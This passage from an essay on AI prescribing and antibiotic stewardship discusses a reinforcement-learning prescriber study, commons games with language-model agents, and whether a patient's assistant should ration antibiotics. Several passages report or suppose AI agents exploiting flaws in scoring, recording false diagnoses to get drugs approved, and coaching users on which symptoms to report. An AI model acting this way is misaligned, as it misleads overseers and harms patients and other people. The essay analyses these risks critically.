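A weight that is too high or too low can do harm. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, trained an artificial prescriber on a virtual ward of 200 patients over 30 days. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. Here the score rose when treatment cleared bacteria and fell with resistance, drug costs and failure to cure.

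The resistance penalty was

η × (r + 20R²)

where r is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria, R is the average share across the ward, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The term with R is the charge for the shared good. It grows steeply, from 0.2 when R is 10% to 5 when R is 50%, before η is applied.

The main version used an η of 0.4. By day 30, the average resistant share was 48.2% with the trained agent and 62.6% with random prescribing. The agent brought the infection under control at least once in 48.2% of infected patients, compared with 32.9% for random prescribing. It did this while choosing the broad drug more often (56.6% of choices, compared with 33.5%), although its use of that drug fell from about 67% on the first day to 38% on the last.

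Lee and Liu then trained separate agents at penalties of 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The agent with the highest penalty almost stopped using the broad drug. It had more resistance and fewer cures than the other two, though it still did better on both measures than random prescribing and two fixed rules. Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections lasted longer without an effective drug and so had more time to spread.

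The model's settings make this explanation plausible. From its growth and kill rates, one can calculate how fast a small population of resistant bacteria changes in a moderate or severe case:

| Treatment | Daily change in resistant bacteria |
|---|---|
| None | +55% |
| Narrow drug | +13% |
| Intermediate drug | +29% |
| Broad drug | −5% |

In the simulation, only the broad drug makes resistant bacteria decline, so an agent that avoids it cannot clear a resistant infection. Real hospitals face a similar problem when only a carbapenem will work. But hospitals restrict carbapenems mainly because bacteria can become resistant to them, and the simulated bacteria can never become resistant to the broad drug. Using it more therefore harms the simulated ward less than it would harm a real one.

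The agent also had to choose one of three drugs for every patient every day, including the uninfected ones, so it could not learn to withhold antibiotics, the simplest form of stewardship. Some of its apparent skill came from the scoring, which awarded 15 points for giving a severe case the broad drug and deducted 80 for giving it to a mild one. Lee and Liu trained only one agent at each penalty, did not calibrate the simulated ward to hospital data, and present the model as a place to test ideas. Still, the model shows that a strong penalty on resistance can produce more resistance if the agent learns to avoid the drug that controls it.

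### Language models sharing a resource

A ward with one trained prescriber avoids the commons problem because nobody else can use up what that prescriber saves. Recent experiments have put several language-model agents in charge of a shared resource.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests whether agents respond to risk and to one another or follow fixed habits. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. When all six pay 2 a round, the pool reaches 120 and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so paying is better for the group only if p is above one half. An agent with a fixed habit of restraint would give up half its savings even at a p of 0.1, when each player would keep an average of 36 if nobody paid.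 The equivalent in medicine would be withholding a useful drug to prevent a negligible amount of resistance.

Agents can also fail to hold back when they should. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites GovSim, a 2024 study in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. The newer study measures how far, and for how long, agents drain a shared energy store below the level at which it refills fastest. Below that level, overuse also reduces how much the store can regain.

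GovSim tested models that are now old, and current ones may do better. Prescribing is harder than these games in one way, because the agents in the games do worse when the resource runs out, while an agent that prescribes meropenem loses nothing when the drug later fails someone else. But a hospital can make the problem easier by giving all its agents the same limit instead of relying on them to cooperate.

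### Where the comparison with clinicians breaks down

Much of the trouble with stewardship software arose because tired, busy people skipped optional reviews, as in COMPASS, and learned to dismiss frequent alerts. An agent can review every prescription on day three, at any hour, and need not give the hundredth alert of the day less attention than the first.

Some remedies that worked on people have no obvious equivalent for AI agents. Justification prompts and peer comparison seem to have worked partly because people wanted to protect their reputations. Software has no reputation to protect, but the company behind it does, so publishing antibiotic rates for each company's software might have a similar effect.

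Copies of one model may also all make the same error. If one doctor in twenty overtreats sinusitis, the harm is limited because the other nineteen don't. Copies of a model may all overtreat the same kind of patient, as when Austin Health's approval software gave every enquirer the same wrong dose of ceftriaxone. Even good advice could do harm if every copy recommended the same narrow-spectrum drug, because this would select for resistance to that drug more strongly than doctors' varied prescribing does. However, a developer can correct every copy at once if someone notices the problem.

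The hardest part of protecting a shared good may be noticing harm to it. In a Utah pilot of autonomous prescribing, a severe adverse event pauses the autonomous prescribing and returns every case to physician review. This safeguard could catch an allergic reaction but not a rise in resistance, which no single patient's case would reveal.

Some AI agents have also evaded rules in tests, exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. These tests do not measure how often an agent would record a false diagnosis to get a drug approved, but even a low rate would matter at scale. At one false diagnosis per 1,000 prescriptions, there would be 100 in every 100,000 prescriptions.

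Doctors who gamed the rules often believed they were helping the patient, and could explain their reasons in an interview. An agent may game a rule because it prevents the agent from finishing its task. A hospital could instruct its agents to report the task as unfinished instead, but it would still need to audit what they record.

### Should a patient's own assistant hold back?

A hospital's prescribing agent serves many patients, so it can reasonably follow a limit the hospital sets for all of them. An assistant that a patient has chosen, and perhaps pays for, is a harder case.

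Those who want the assistant to enforce the limit on antibiotics can argue that overuse harms people who have no say in the conversation. Millions of patients may ask similar assistants about a sore throat. If every assistant argued for the treatment with the best odds for its user, or taught users which symptoms to report to get a prescription, they could undo years of work to improve outpatient prescribing.

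The opposing argument, as with doctors, is that patients need somebody wholly on their side. A software developer also has no obvious authority to ration medicine. Harm to other people could be counted twice, too. In the example used for TREAT, subtracting 8 days for this harm set the threshold for the broad drug at a 10% chance of needing it. If the assistant subtracts those 8 days before presenting the patient's case and the hospital's software subtracts them again, the threshold rises to 18%.

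Developers' published rules allow both positions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, the models are meant to help users with their own goals, within limits OpenAI sets, and to avoid harming other people. With antibiotics, the first aim favours the user's interests, while the second could extend to later patients.

The stewardship record supports putting the limit where the prescription is issued, so that everyone faces the same rule and one body can be held accountable for it. The patient's assistant could then argue for the patient, as long as it did not misstate symptoms or help the patient to do so. It could still discourage antibiotics for a cold, since they would not help the patient.

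If an assistant carries a limit, there is a strong case for disclosing it, because a patient who knows that the advice gives weight to other people can ask for a second opinion. Utah requires Doctronic to tell users that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain, but not how the software weighs a patient's interests against other people's.

Disclosing the limit may alarm someone who is ill, and it shows a determined patient what to argue against. The disclosure can also go unread. In the study of switching to tablets, clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time. A sentence in the advice itself would reach more people, and the assistant could include it only when the limit changed the recommendation.

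A developer who alone adopted and disclosed such a limit might lose users to a rival without one. Developers would then face the same problem as the herders on Hardin's pasture, where the first to show restraint is at a disadvantage. A common rule for all prescribing agents would remove that disadvantage.
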